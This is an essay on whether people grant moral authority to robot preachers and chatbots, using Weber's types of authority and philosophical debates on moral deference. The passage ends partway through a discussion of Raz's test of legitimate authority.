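# When people defer to AI in roles that carry moral authority

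## What moral authority is and where machines are being given it

Someone has moral authority when other people treat their saying that something is right or wrong as a reason to accept it. Parents, teachers and clergy have it in most societies, to varying degrees. Over the past decade, machines have begun to take on some of the roles that carry it. In 2017 a robot named BlessU-2 began reading blessings in five languages at the Lutheran State Church in Wittenberg, Germany. Two years later the Kodaiji temple in Kyoto introduced Mindar, a humanoid robot that is modeled on the Buddhist deity of mercy and delivers sermons. *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) describes such machines as still rare, but chatbots are common. ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users in early 2026, according to *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law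 and colleagues, 2026), and millions of people talk with chatbots that their makers present as spiritual guides or even as deities.

### Authority, power, persuasion and expertise

The German sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that a person can carry out their will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. Authority is narrower because it requires people to obey at least partly willingly, believing that the person giving orders has a right to give them. In Weber's example, a large bank that can push its rivals into a cartel has power over them, but it has authority only if its managers can expect the rivals to obey their orders regardless of content.

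Weber also excluded from authority any influence that comes from personal attraction or skill in discussion. This matters for chatbots, which cannot compel anyone and whose most obvious strength is fluent discussion. On Weber's definitions, a chatbot that persuades someone has influence, but it has authority only if the person also believes that its word ought to count. Weber conceded that the line between influence and authority is often impossible to draw sharply in practice.

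In *Between Past and Future*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt (1961) distinguished authority from argument. Persuasion takes place between equals, either of whom may reject the other's reasons, while authority rests on a hierarchy that both sides accept. A person who argues for obedience has therefore set authority aside for the moment, and a person who uses force has already lost it. Arendt took the relation of adults to children and of teachers to pupils as the simplest case, and thought that authority was failing even there. Few sermons fit so strict a division, since most preachers both pronounce and argue in the same sermon, but the distinction is still useful for describing how listeners respond.

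Expertise is harder to tell apart from authority. A doctor's diagnosis gives a patient a reason to believe it, and philosophers call a person whose judgments work in this way a theoretical authority. The directives of a practical authority, such as a legislature, are reasons to act, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains. Moral authority has something of both, because someone who accepts that an act is wrong acquires a reason not to do it. But it has no equivalent of a doctor's licence. The philosopher Alison Hills observes in *Moral Testimony* (2013) that there are no accredited or universally recognised moral experts, and that disagreement in ethics makes them hard to identify. Hills does not think this is decisive, since a person in doubt needs only someone with the right experience and good judgment on the question at hand. But knowing a moral tradition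 is different from having the standing to tell others how to live. A grandmother who has read none of a scripture may have a good deal of moral authority, while a scholar who knows it by heart may have none.

People can also credit authority to someone who does not deserve it. Political philosophers say someone has de facto authority when people generally obey because they believe that person has a right to be obeyed. Authority in the normative sense requires that the right be real. Weber, who sorted authority into traditional, charismatic and legal-rational kinds, was interested only in what followers believe. He classed war heroes, shamans and a religious founder he half suspected of fraud as charismatic, because their followers all treated them as exceptional.

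Perceived moral authority is the moral authority that people believe a person or system has, whether or not it deserves it. Surveys and experiments measure only this perception. When Zheng and colleagues asked Americans whether chatbots are "trusted authorities to give moral advice", they learned what the respondents believed, but establishing whether that belief is correct requires a separate argument.

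### Deferring and being convinced

Moral deference means accepting a moral judgment because of who or what gave it, rather than because of the reasons offered. Suppose a priest tells a parishioner that eating meat is wrong. She defers if she accepts this because her priest said it. But if the priest describes how farms raise and kill animals, and she concludes for herself that the suffering outweighs her pleasure in the food, the priest has convinced her. She could have reached the same view after hearing the same considerations from a stranger or someone she dislikes. Hills, who uses a friend instead of a priest in her version of the example, calls a moral verdict given without reasons "pure moral testimony."

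A parishioner who takes her priest's word that pigs feel pain is deferring on a factual question, and hardly anyone objects to that. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) gives the example of a physicist who teaches that matter has more than four phases. Listeners believe this without checking because the physicist seems to know. Many philosophers find the same deference odd on questions of right and wrong, where they think it important that people make up their own minds.

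In ordinary life, people often weigh an adviser's reasons and defer to the adviser at the same time. Landes and colleagues describe someone who decides against buying an expensive mountain bike, partly because a friend has pointed out that it would be slow and uncomfortable on a flat, paved commute, and partly because the friend's opinion is usually worth having. A change of mind alone therefore does not show how much of it was deference. Landes and colleagues look for two signs of deference: the same advice persuades people more when they think well of the adviser, and a bare recommendation persuades them as much as one with reasons attached. Neither sign is conclusive, since people may read the reasons more carefully when they trust the adviser.

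Some moral deference is unobjectionable. Hills reports widespread agreement that children may accept moral claims on trust, and that perhaps adults may too if they have good reason to think their own judgment is too biased or flawed.

### What clergy and teachers do

Priests, pastors and teachers perform several tasks that carry moral weight, and these tasks require different amounts of judgment from the people they serve. Rites require the least, since a blessing contains no argument for the congregation to assess. A rite is valid if the right person performs it in the right form, so even a dull or unlikeable priest can perform a valid wedding. Kenyon College's *The Priest and the Prophet (Max Weber)*, a summary of Weber's account for students, describes the priest as a ritual functionary whose authority rests in the office rather than the person.

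Clergy also interpret texts. In *The Sociology of Religion*, Weber distinguished scriptures, which contain a religion's revelations and traditions, from dogmas, which are priests' interpretations of them. Priests decided which writings were sacred, taught them to the laity and adapted them to the way people lived. Once a religion had organised its followers into congregations, priests had to consider the laity's needs to keep their members, so believers had some influence over the priests who interpreted the texts for them.

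Counsel is more private. A pastor may hear from someone about a failing marriage or money missing from an employer's till, and then has to say what that person ought to do. Good counsel draws on knowledge of the person as well as the doctrine, and the pastor will probably see them again next week.

Teachers, like parents, correct children, often before the children can weigh the reasons. Weber thought that the authority of parents and schools extended to forming character. Deference is easiest to defend in teaching and child-rearing, where a bad adviser could also do lasting damage.

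All of this involves setting an example. Jackson and colleagues argue that clergy live by the tenets of their faith as well as reciting them, and so show others that the tenets deserve belief. A machine can reproduce a sermon word for word without living by those tenets.

### Scripted robots, chatbots in a role and general chatbots

Researchers have studied machines in three quite different arrangements, and a result from one of them need not hold in another.

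A scripted robot delivers words that people wrote beforehand. The best-known robot clergy, physical machines that preach, bless or perform rites, are scripted. Mindar gives the same 25-minute sermon on the Heart Sutra, a short Buddhist scripture, every time, turning its head and torso towards different parts of the room as sound and light effects play. A visitor who leaves unmoved has judged the robot as a messenger, or the temple that installed it, but has learned nothing about whether a machine can reason morally. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that some worshippers may see such a robot as an instrument of the temple, the same kind of thing as a laptop playing a recording. Those worshippers would still attribute any authority in the sermon to the temple.

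An institution or company gives a chatbot its role, title, sources and setting, but the chatbot composes each answer afresh. A religious chatbot is conversational software that its operators offer as a source of religious teaching or guidance, sometimes in the voice of a priest or deity. A school does something similar when it presents a chatbot to pupils as their tutor. BuddhaBot Plus, which a group led by Seiji Kumagai at Kyoto University built in 2023 on the model behind ChatGPT, answers questions with passages from Buddhist scripture and then adds its own interpretations, according to Adnkronos' *Japanese Group Develops Buddhist AI Humanoid Robot* (2026). In Bhutan, where Buddhism is the state religion, the Commission for Monastic Affairs has started a project to introduce it. Here, software does some of the interpretive work that Weber assigned to priests, with official backing that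 an anonymous website would lack. Such backing can be lost quickly. The site Catholic.com launched an AI "priest" in 2024 and withdrew its clerical title within two days, after a public backlash.

People open ChatGPT or a similar general chatbot for help with a spreadsheet and then ask it whether they owe an estranged brother a visit. Philosophers and psychologists use the term artificial moral adviser for an AI system that people consult about what they ought to do, and a general chatbot becomes one as soon as somebody asks it such a question. Because it has no title or congregation, whatever standing it has with the user must come from other sources, perhaps the quality of its earlier answers, its manner, or the user's belief that it knows nearly everything.

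Both sorts of chatbot run on large language models. Developers first train a model on very large datasets, from which it learns patterns in language. They then refine its behaviour in a stage that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls post-training. To answer, the model calculates which fragments of text are likely to come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete.

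Landes and colleagues conclude from this that deference to a chatbot is particularly inappropriate, because its advice does not arise from any commitment to truth or to other values. The argument is weaker against using a chatbot without deferring to it, because a reader who weighs the reasons in an answer relies on their own judgment, and how the machine arrived at those reasons matters much less. The argument is also open to dispute because developers use post-training to deliberately steer a model towards some kinds of answer and away from others, so the advice may reflect somebody's values even if the model has none.

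In February 2026 Kumagai's group showed the press Buddharoid, a humanoid robot about 130 centimetres tall that wears a monk's work clothes and runs BuddhaBot Plus. Feedback from Bhutan had persuaded the developers that a physical form would matter in religious settings, and Kyoto University's *New Buddhist AI Humanoid Robot “Buddharoid” Unveiled by Professor Kumagai and Team* (2026) lists "embodiment" as a main aim of the project. The university also expects Buddharoid to answer sensitive questions that people hesitate to ask other people, according to an AFP report in The Express Tribune's *AI robot monk unveiled in Japan* (2026), which would extend the robot's role from preaching to counsel. Buddharoid holds live conversations, while Mindar gives recorded sermons (Tokyo Weekender, 2026), so we can't assume that evidence about how visitors respond to Mindar also applies to Buddharoid.

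### Undue deference and value homogenization

Giving machines these roles creates two risks. The first is undue deference, which is moral deference beyond what the adviser's reliability, accountability and fit with the person's own values would justify. Reliability is hard to establish in ethics because, as Hills argues, there are no recognised experts to check against. Accountability concerns who answers for bad advice. A pastor answers to a congregation and often a bishop, but a person who acts on a chatbot's answer may have no one to go back to. Fit matters because the same answer can suit one person and not another. For example, an observant Jew who asks about working on a Saturday may get advice that assumes a secular life. Deference can be undue even when the advice is right. The second risk is that people reject sound advice merely because a machine produced it.

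Value homogenization is a fall in the variety of moral views across people or communities. Teaching institutions have had comparable effects; Weber noted how much schools determined which forms of speech and writing people regarded as correct. But a priest speaks to one congregation, and the priest in the next town may disagree, whereas a single language model can answer hundreds of millions of people. Homogenization and deference are separable risks. If a million users each weighed the same good argument and found it convincing, their views would converge without deference, and if chatbots told each user what that user already believed, people could defer heavily while remaining as divided as before. Convergence is not always a loss, as the near-universal condemnation of slavery suggests.

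The evidence appears to conflict on whether people grant machines moral authority. Jackson and colleagues found that visitors to temples in Kyoto and Singapore rated robot preachers as less credible than human ones. But in surveys of 695 Americans, Zheng and colleagues found that more religious people reported asking chatbots for moral advice more often.

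## What Weber's three kinds of authority predict about machines

The temple visitors who doubted robot preachers and the religious Americans who ask chatbots for moral advice may have wanted different things from a machine. Weber's account helps explain the difference because it sorts authority by the grounds on which people accept it. People may accept a machine's authority on one ground even if they have little reason to accept it on another.

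Weber observed that people obey out of habit, affection, material advantage and other motives, but he thought these could not sustain a system of authority without a belief in its legitimacy, which every such system tries to cultivate. He defined obedience as acting on a command because it is a command, whatever one thinks of its content, which is close to moral deference.

Weber distinguished three pure types of legitimate authority. Legal-rational authority rests on a belief that certain rules are legally valid and that people who hold office under them may give orders. Traditional authority rests on a belief that long-established customs are sacred. Charismatic authority rests on devotion to a person's exceptional holiness, heroism or character. Weber used these types to identify the different beliefs that support a particular ruler or church, though he did not expect to find any type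 in pure form. The types can be used in the same way to identify the beliefs that support a machine's authority.

### Traditional authority

Under traditional authority, people obey someone whom custom has put in charge, such as a patriarch or a hereditary chief, and owe him personal loyalty. Custom settles part of what he may command and leaves the rest to his discretion, but he risks his position if he oversteps the customary limits. New rules are difficult to introduce openly. Talcott Parsons, who edited the English translation of Weber's book, explains in its introduction that they had to be presented as old rules that had fallen into disuse.

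Machines have no lineage of this kind. According to *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (Ahmad, 2026), scholarly authority in Islam has historically depended on juristic method, the consensus of scholars and chains of transmission, which record who passed a teaching to whom. A chatbot can recite a saying of the Prophet along with its whole chain of transmission, but the chatbot is not part of that chain.

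A machine can still be connected to a tradition, however. A temple or a council of scholars can install it and vouch for it, or developers can confine it to an old text. The Hindu guru, as Weber describes him in *The Sociology Of Religion*, is a partial precedent. His pupils owed him an obedience that came before loyalty to their families, but he passed on knowledge he had acquired from others and taught by commission rather than on his own authority. A commissioned machine might hold a little of the same standing, though the guru's pupils revered a man who had directed their lives for years.

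A machine that borrows its authority from a tradition should lose it when it departs from that tradition. Ahmad warns that language models can invent Quranic verses, misquote the Prophet or confuse weakly attested sayings with sound ones. A secular reader may see such an error as an ordinary mistake, but for a believer it breaches the limits of the tradition that gave the answer its authority. A robot that repeats a fixed sermon should therefore be less likely to lose authority than a chatbot that composes its answers. Machines may also gain acceptance over time, since new technology can become customary. The Ottoman authorities resisted the printing press until the eighteenth century, partly because they feared errors in copies of the Quran, but printed Qurans are now ordinary.

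### Charismatic authority and apparent omniscience

The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society describes charisma as a relationship rather than a personality trait, because it lies in how followers see the leader. On that reading, a machine can have charisma without an inner life if enough people treat it as exceptional.

Keeping those people is harder. Weber thought that followers want proof, originally a miracle, and drift away from a leader who fails for long. Chinese emperors did public penance after droughts and floods, because such disasters suggested they had lost the favour of heaven. A purely charismatic leader also scorns a regular income and imposes new duties on followers, whereas chatbot companies sell monthly subscriptions and a user who dislikes an answer can close the window. Holy people often convince others through credibility-enhancing displays, which are acts that would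 leave someone worse off if they did not hold the belief they profess. A machine cannot fast, give away its property or go to prison for a belief.

A machine can display knowledge, and *The Social Robot as ‘Charismatic Leader’* (Gladden, 2014) gives the fullest argument that this could be enough to win followers. It describes three kinds of robot that people might follow. The "Saint-Martyr" attracts them by superior morality, the "Superintelligence" by superhuman knowledge and the "Seducer" by personal allure. Gladden distinguishes the appeal of the Superintelligence from ordinary expertise. People consult an expert because the expert's knowledge is useful, but they would follow this robot because they found its knowledge intoxicating and wanted to be close to it. Gladden also expects obedience to build up through many small acts, so that people discover they are obeying a machine without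 having decided to.

Gladden drew the three kinds from fiction and from efforts to design robots, so they are better evidence of what people imagine than of how people behave. Gladden concedes that people in 2014 obeyed machines mainly as extensions of human power, as when a recorded voice told them to stand clear of a train's doors. The Saint-Martyr also has a problem that novelists can ignore, because a robot with a backup copy gives up very little when it sacrifices itself. But researchers could still test the distinction between useful and intoxicating knowledge. Users who abandon a chatbot as soon as a rival proves more accurate were probably treating it as an expert, while charisma would better explain why users stayed and defended it.

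In the University of Michigan interview *Are you there, AI?*, the anthropologist Webb Keane offers a different model, comparing "godbots" to oracles. He and the law professor Scott Shapiro coined the word for chatbots that give moral advice with an air of divine authority, some in the voice of Krishna or Jesus. A person who casts cowrie shells or reads the entrails of a sacrificed animal appears to draw on a source that knows more than people do, and nobody can inspect how the source works. Chatbots are similarly opaque. They also tend to give one firm answer, while a search engine returns a list of sources that may disagree. Keane stresses that secular people are drawn to them too, since they need only believe that AI surpasses human beings.

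People easily forget that an oracle's answer has human sources. Keane's example is the Moral Machine, an online game from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which players chose whom a driverless car should kill when it could not save everyone. More than a million people played, which made the results look like the judgment of humanity, but the players were overwhelmingly males under 35 who liked computer games. If Keane is right, people should defer less to a chatbot's moral answer once they learn whose opinions went into it.

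Keane was describing the chatbots of 2023, and whether a chatbot gives a single confident answer depends partly on its design. Ansari Chat, one of the Islamic chatbots in Ahmad's survey, presents several scholarly views. Opacity is harder to remove, because even a chatbot that cites its sources doesn't show how it weighed them.

Oracles also fit awkwardly under charisma, because people aren't devoted to the shells used in divination. Weber mentions oracles as one way for a movement to choose a new leader after the first has died. The successor's legitimacy then depends on the legitimacy of the technique, which Weber saw as a step towards legal authority. People who treat a chatbot as an oracle may likewise trust the procedure without admiring the machine.

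Trust in a procedure can survive many failures if someone else takes the blame. *The Sociology of Religion* notes that a magician who failed might be killed, while priests could blame the god or tell worshippers that they had not honoured him enough. Chatbot users who blame a bad answer on their own badly worded question protect the machine in much the same way.

### Legal-rational authority without an office

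People who obey a legal-rational authority obey an impersonal order of rules. They follow an official's instructions because of the office, and only on matters within it. Officials are trained, keep written records and answer to superiors, and anyone can appeal a decision to a higher office. The ideal official works without hatred or passion and treats people in the same situation alike. In *Economy and Society* (English edition 1978), Weber wrote that bureaucracy comes closer to perfection the more it is "dehumanized", because love, hatred and other personal feelings cannot be calculated.

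A machine might seem ideal for such work, since it has no relatives to favour and does not tire of answering callers. *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (2024) treats the use of AI in government as a continuation of what Weber called rationalization, the long process of replacing traditional beliefs with rules based on logic and efficiency. It notes that researchers have already described an "algorithmic bureaucracy" in British local government.

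But a general chatbot lacks most of what makes an official's impersonality acceptable. No rule limits the subjects it may give answers on. Weber pointed out that even papal infallibility covers only what a pope declares in his official capacity, not his private affairs. No similar boundary separates a chatbot's answer about a tax form from its answer about a dying parent. A chatbot's answers are also hard to appeal. In Islamic ethics, a scholar who issues a ruling is accountable for it to the community and God. Ahmad argues that when a chatbot produces something like a ruling, responsibility spreads across developers, institutions, data curators and the model, and the user may have nowhere to contest it.

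Different machines also apply different rules. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a test in which researchers gave four language models three moral dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. All four were more willing than human participants to pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley. Claude was very reluctant to push someone off a bridge or give up one patient for five others, while the other three models were willing. A person who asked two chatbots such a question might well get answers based on two different moral codes, neither of which had been enacted by a legislature or church.

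Whether this lack of a mandate matters to people depends on what they want from authority. Engel, who writes about government rather than religion, uses political science's distinction between input legitimacy, which comes from the right people having conferred the power, and output legitimacy, which comes from solving problems well. In one experiment, participants earned money at a tedious task and paid 30 percent of it as a tax, which went to organisations on a list of ten. They could pay extra for a say in which organisations received it, and they paid more when their say was larger. But most of them correctly expected other participants to favour organisations they found acceptable themselves. Engel concludes that they wanted influence mainly to get the result they preferred.

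If people treat moral advice in the same way, a chatbot with no mandate could earn authority by giving good answers. Engel summarises Weber's rational type as government that solves real social problems. Weber himself based it on belief in the legality of rules, and by that definition good answers are not enough. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) similarly warns against treating a well-aligned system as automatically legitimate, because this mistakes performance for authorization. Results are also harder to judge in ethics than in tax policy. For example, a man who reports his brother to the police on a chatbot's advice will never see what would have happened if he had kept quiet.

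A machine's authority may also be fragile when no institution supports it. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that AI extends legal-rational authority without the accountability that Weber took for granted, so a single prominent failure can bring down trust in the whole system. After such a failure, a ministry can often recover by reforming itself or replacing its leaders. The paper's example is an automated system at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions that wrongly flagged around 200,000 legitimate benefit claims as possible fraud. A chatbot that gives moral advice on its own has even less institutional support than that system, which operated inside a government department.

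### Charisma of office, priests and prophets

Weber thought pure charisma existed only while a movement was forming. When the leader dies, the followers need a successor and a steady income, so they have to turn charisma into something more routine. Some look for a child who shows particular signs, as Tibetan Buddhists do when choosing a Dalai Lama. Others treat the gift as hereditary. Christian churches passed it on by ritual, through anointing, consecration and the laying on of hands. This created what Weber called the charisma of office, a sacred standing that belongs to a post, whoever holds it. At first, only martyrs and ascetics with a personal gift could absolve mortal sins, but later any bishop or priest could. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society calls charisma of office perhaps the most important way religions make charisma routine.

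Charisma of office, which a rite confers, looks like the most promising route to authority for a machine. If a priest's sins do not spoil his blessing, a robot's lack of holiness should not be decisive either. But a church would have to be willing to perform the rite on a machine. Catholic.com's AI "priest" was never ordained, which may be one reason it lost the title.

Christians have also fought for centuries over whether office is enough to give a minister religious authority. The Donatists of Roman North Africa denied that unworthy clergy could give valid sacraments, and the Quakers called a preacher who relied on his office a "hireling." The same robot should therefore be received differently in different churches. Believers who think office is enough should accept a machine that their church has properly commissioned and be especially offended by one that it has not. The commission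 should make no difference to believers who look for the spirit in the preacher.

Weber's contrast between priest and prophet also implies that a machine fits the role of prophet badly. In *The Sociology of Religion*, a priest claims authority through service in a sacred tradition and a prophet through a personal call. No human organization appoints prophets, hardly any have come from the priestly class, and they typically preach without a fee. A machine has makers, owners and running costs, and a chatbot that speaks as Krishna has not received a call.

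The role of priest suits machines better. For Weber, a priesthood was mainly a specialised group that ran a continuing form of worship, tied to particular norms, places, times and communities. Mindar gives one sermon on one scripture at one temple, so it fits into this kind of worship much more easily than an app that anyone can open anywhere. But Mindar is part of the equipment, and the priests still run the worship.

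### One answer, presented in three ways

Suppose a woman has looked after her father, who has dementia, for six years. She is exhausted and asks a chatbot, "May I stop caring for my father?" It answers that she may hand his daily care to others if she makes sure he is safe and continues to visit him. The wording stays the same throughout, and only the presentation changes.

In the first version, the answer appears on her church's website, along with a statement that a panel of ordained clergy has approved the chatbot. Custom and the charisma of office both give the answer authority. She may accept it because the church has guided her family for generations, and she may barely notice that software wrote it. The answer could lose that authority if it seems to conflict with the commandment to honour her parents, or if her own priest disagrees with it.

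In the second version, the chatbot speaks as a saint who nursed the dying and caught a fatal disease from them. "You have done enough" might comfort the user more from such a figure than from a committee. But the real saint's authority came from what she gave up, and the chatbot has made no such sacrifice. A devout user may be the first to notice this, because she knows the saint's life. If she asked again a week later and the chatbot told her to carry on, it would probably lose its authority over her.

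The third version presents the answer as the application of a published code. Under one article, a grown child's duty of daily care ends if it would seriously damage the child's health, as long as someone else takes over. She can look up the article and check that it covers her case. This version should lose its authority if her neighbour gets a different answer in the same situation, or if she learns that the company wrote the code last month and nobody reviews the decisions.

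The first two versions give the same reasons, so a difference in acceptance between them would be evidence of deference. The third is harder to interpret because the article gives her an additional reason, which she might find fair and convincing. To separate persuasion from deference, an experiment would have to show everyone the article and vary only whether it came from a recognised code. It would also need a version with no label, since a plain chatbot may have some standing of its own.

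### Commands, advice and whether people should obey

The weakest point in applying Weber's account to chatbots is that he wrote about commands, while chatbots mostly advise. He considered an administrative staff vital to every type of authority, because the habit of obedience does not last unless somebody applies and enforces the order. Nobody checks whether the woman did as the chatbot suggested. She can also ask again until she gets the answer she wants, which subjects of a chief or a tax office cannot do.

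Some of Weber's religious figures governed nobody. *The Sociology of Religion* places the teacher of ethics close to the prophet. This teacher gathers disciples and counsels private individuals on personal matters, but may have no means to compel them. A chatbot that people consult about their families resembles this teacher more than it resembles a ruler. Weber's account of the belief that a source's word ought to count therefore still applies, but his claims about enforcement do not. Authority of this kind is harder to observe than obedience to orders, because someone who follows advice may have intended to do the same thing anyway.

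Weber's account also does not settle whether people should obey. Engel points out that legitimacy has a descriptive and a prescriptive sense, and Weber supplies only the descriptive one. If a label from an ordained body doubled the number of people who accepted a chatbot's answer, this would confirm a prediction about perceived moral authority, but the answer would be no better.

Weber's theory allows for mixtures of authority, so researchers also risk making almost any result fit it afterwards. A supporter of the theory could credit tradition if people trusted a robot monk, and cite the robot's lack of charisma if they did not. The theory is useful only if researchers state in advance which ground of authority they are changing and what result the theory predicts.

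### A fourth type or a mixture

Some scholars think Weber's three types are no longer enough to describe AI's authority. In *Will Power Return to the Clouds?*, Torkestani and Mansouri (2025) argue that Weber's scheme explains historical transitions but doesn't account for the opacity of computation. They add "rational-technical" authority, which draws its legitimacy from statistical optimisation and claims of objectivity. They also propose an "agentic-technical" type for AI agents that plan and pursue goals partly on their own, which shifts accountability to people and machines together.

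Their case is strongest when one asks what people are trusting. Weber called bureaucratic authority rational because it follows rules that people can analyse. A citizen who pays a tax bill, for example, trusts rules that she could look up. Trust in a chatbot's moral judgment falls outside this definition because it is trust in a calculation that even the chatbot's developers cannot write out as rules. It does not rest on custom either, and the chatbot need not have a personality that people admire.

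Ahmad defines "algorithmic religious authority" as the legitimacy that people perceive in computational systems when they produce religious guidance or interpretation. This definition identifies what holds the authority but not why people grant it, so the authority could be a new type or one of Weber's three. Ahmad does describe something that looks new. Muslim jurists expect the schools of law to disagree, and they place a ruling within a particular line of interpretation. Most chatbots give a single fluent answer, which can make one school's opinion look like the consensus of all of them. The answer then appears to carry more authority than an individual jurist would claim.

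Weber, however, expected the three kinds of authority to mix, and thought that the belief behind any authority was "seldom altogether simple." Even belief in legality becomes a habit, and so partly a tradition. *Algorithmic Authority* (2022), a study of Bitcoin, finds a similar mixture in a machine. Algorithms draw most heavily on rational-legal ideals because they seem objective, while the religious language around Bitcoin's creator indirectly gives the currency some charisma. Opaque authority is also older than machines. Oracles were opaque, and Weber noted that bureaucracies keep official secrets and rule through knowledge that outsiders lack.

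For now, a mixture of Weber's three types explains a chatbot's authority better than a fourth type does, because each part of its appeal has a precedent and nobody has yet identified a belief that applies only to computation. Torkestani and Mansouri themselves report that people rely heavily on AI while expressing little trust in it. Authority in Weber's sense requires a belief in legitimacy, so heavy use cannot establish a fourth type. Evidence for one would have to come from people who defer to an answer because a computer calculated it, when no institution, persona or code of rules supports the answer and they have no record of the computer's accuracy.

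The predictions below concern how readily people accept the same moral answer under different conditions. They also suggest how the temple visitors and the religious Americans could both be behaving consistently. People may compare a robot in a pulpit with a priest, who has an office and a life of devotion, but compare a chatbot on a phone with an oracle, which needs neither.

| Ground of authority | Deference should rise when | Deference should fall when |
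|---|---|---|
| Tradition | A trusted religious body installs the machine and it keeps to familiar texts | It gives a novel ruling or misquotes scripture |
| Charisma of office | A church commissions the machine and its members believe that the office does the work | Members expect clergy to be personally holy, or no church has commissioned it |
| Personal charisma | It seems to know more than any human being and gives one firm answer | It fails publicly, or users learn whose opinions shaped its answers |
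| Legal-rational rules | Similar cases get similar answers under a published code, and a named body hears appeals | Answers vary with the wording of the question, or nobody reviews them |
| Computation alone (the possible fourth type) | People learn only that a computer calculated the answer | No fall expected when people learn that no institution or code stands behind it |

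## Arguments about when moral deference is justified

Weber's account predicts which machines people will defer to, but it doesn't settle whether they should. Philosophers have argued about moral deference since at least the 1990s, mostly with friends and priests in mind. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines an app that answers moral questions as readily as Google Maps gives directions. A user who wants a steak but worries about the animal's suffering can type in a query and get a verdict. Howell thinks that relying on this app would be wrong in a way that relying on Google Maps isn't, even if users knew the app was reliable.

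### Why deferring on moral questions seems odd

In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), Sarah McGrath treats the oddity of moral deference as a problem for moral realists, who hold that there are moral facts regardless of what anyone thinks. If such facts exist, some people should be better than others at discovering them, and deferring to those people should seem no stranger than deferring to a geographer.

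Hills explains the oddity by distinguishing knowledge from moral understanding, which she describes as a set of six abilities. Take the woman who asks a chatbot whether she may stop caring for her father. If she understands why she may, she can follow someone else's explanation and give one in her own words. She can reach the verdict from the reasons and supply the reasons when given only the verdict. She can also do both in a similar case, such as when her brother asks whether he may stop supporting his grown son. If she has only heard "yes", she may know the right answer without being able to do any of this. Hills compares these abilities to know-how, such as riding a bicycle, which people acquire by practice rather than by being told.

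Hills also thinks that a right action done out of deference lacks moral worth. Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give the correct change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. Hills adds a third, who does so because someone told him it was right. He does the right thing, and perhaps means well, but the reasons that make it right played no part in his choice.

Howell doubts that a lack of understanding is the only problem with moral deference. He imagines Urkel, who has mastered moral theory but has no moral intuitions, so he has to look up whether causing needless pain is bad. Once he has the answer, he can derive and defend verdicts as well as anyone. Another character, Ursula, can barely explain her decisions, but she reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it. Howell finds her more admirable than Urkel. On this view, people who defer gain a belief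 with little connection to their feelings, motives and other beliefs. For example, someone who learns from an app that suffering is bad may still not care about it.

Hills replies that moral beliefs people reach by themselves can be just as isolated. A person might "just see" that stem cell research is acceptable without connecting this to anything else they believe. A true belief taken on trust could also be the first step towards a better character, with the feelings and reasons coming later.

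### Why deferring can be the responsible choice

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa 2012) argues that relying on others in ethics poses no special problem. In one example, a couple planning their wedding wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more. They have an interest in the answer being yes, so thinking harder may only give them more chances to talk themselves into it. They do better to ask a friend whose judgment they trust. People also differ in how well they recognise unfairness. Sliwa compares this skill to reading an X-ray, where someone who has seen many cases notices what a beginner misses.

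Sliwa thinks the examples philosophers use against moral deference seem odd for reasons other than the deference itself. A man who phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his new suit to save a drowning child is alarming because he doesn't already know the answer, but since he doesn't, phoning is the best thing he can do. Deferring to a friend about whether to eat meat seems odd because thoughtful, well-informed people disagree about it, so another equally trustworthy friend might have given the opposite answer. Similarly, if experts disagree about whether a painting is a Monet, its owner can't settle the question by picking one of them.

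Dowding (2023) objects in *Ethical Expertise and Moral Authority* that people like the engaged couple want facts, reassurance and discussion, and still make the decision themselves. This is true of a lot of advice, but Sliwa also considers a version in which the couple know the parents would happily pay and are unsure only whether it is reasonable to ask them. If the couple distrust their own judgment on that, they have a good reason to accept their friend's.

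The philosopher David Enoch goes further in *Moral Deference* (2014), arguing that people have a duty, other things being equal, to minimise their risk of doing wrong, and that this duty sometimes requires them to defer. In his main example, which Dowding quotes, an Israeli narrator tends to support each war when it breaks out and to be ashamed of that support a few weeks later. His colleague Alon criticises these wars from the first day. When another war begins, the narrator thinks it is justified, Alon does not, and the narrator has the deciding vote on its funding. Enoch says the narrator should vote against the funding, because trusting his own judgment would expose other people to a needlessly high risk of being wronged.

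Dowding agrees about the vote but denies that Alon has superior moral knowledge. The narrator's only evidence of this is his own later opinion, so Alon has shown only that he stays level-headed while others are caught up in patriotic feeling. This hardly matters for the vote, but it limits how far the narrator should trust Alon, since a good record on wars is no reason to follow him on abortion.

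Gopal Sreenivasan (2023) sees no "stain" in accepting advice from someone who knows what is right when you do not. Hills has reservations about deference but accepts it for some people. She compares moral understanding to temperance. A temperate person has one glass of wine, but someone who can't stop at one should not try to imitate her. Similarly, some people should practise making moral judgments, while others would do better to find a good adviser and follow the advice. Philosophers still disagree about whether a capable adult loses something by deferring to a reliable source. She probably loses some understanding, but that is a poor reason to turn down better advice when someone else could be badly hurt.

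### Raz's test, applied to a pastor and a chatbot

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a general test of legitimate authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). An authority is legitimate for a person if she would comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by following its directives than by trying to act on those reasons directly. These reasons include her duties to others, so an authority can pass the test without helping her get what she wants. Legitimacy can vary with the person and the subject. For example, an expert on drugs may have less reason than other citizens to accept a government's judgment about which drugs are safe.

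Raz also claimed that a legitimate directive replaces the reasons behind it. When two people take a quarrel to an arbitrator, the arbitrator weighs their reasons, and they should then act on the decision instead of those reasons. Weighing the reasons again, with the decision as one more consideration, would defeat the purpose of arbitration. In later work Raz added that deciding some matters for oneself is more important than deciding them correctly.

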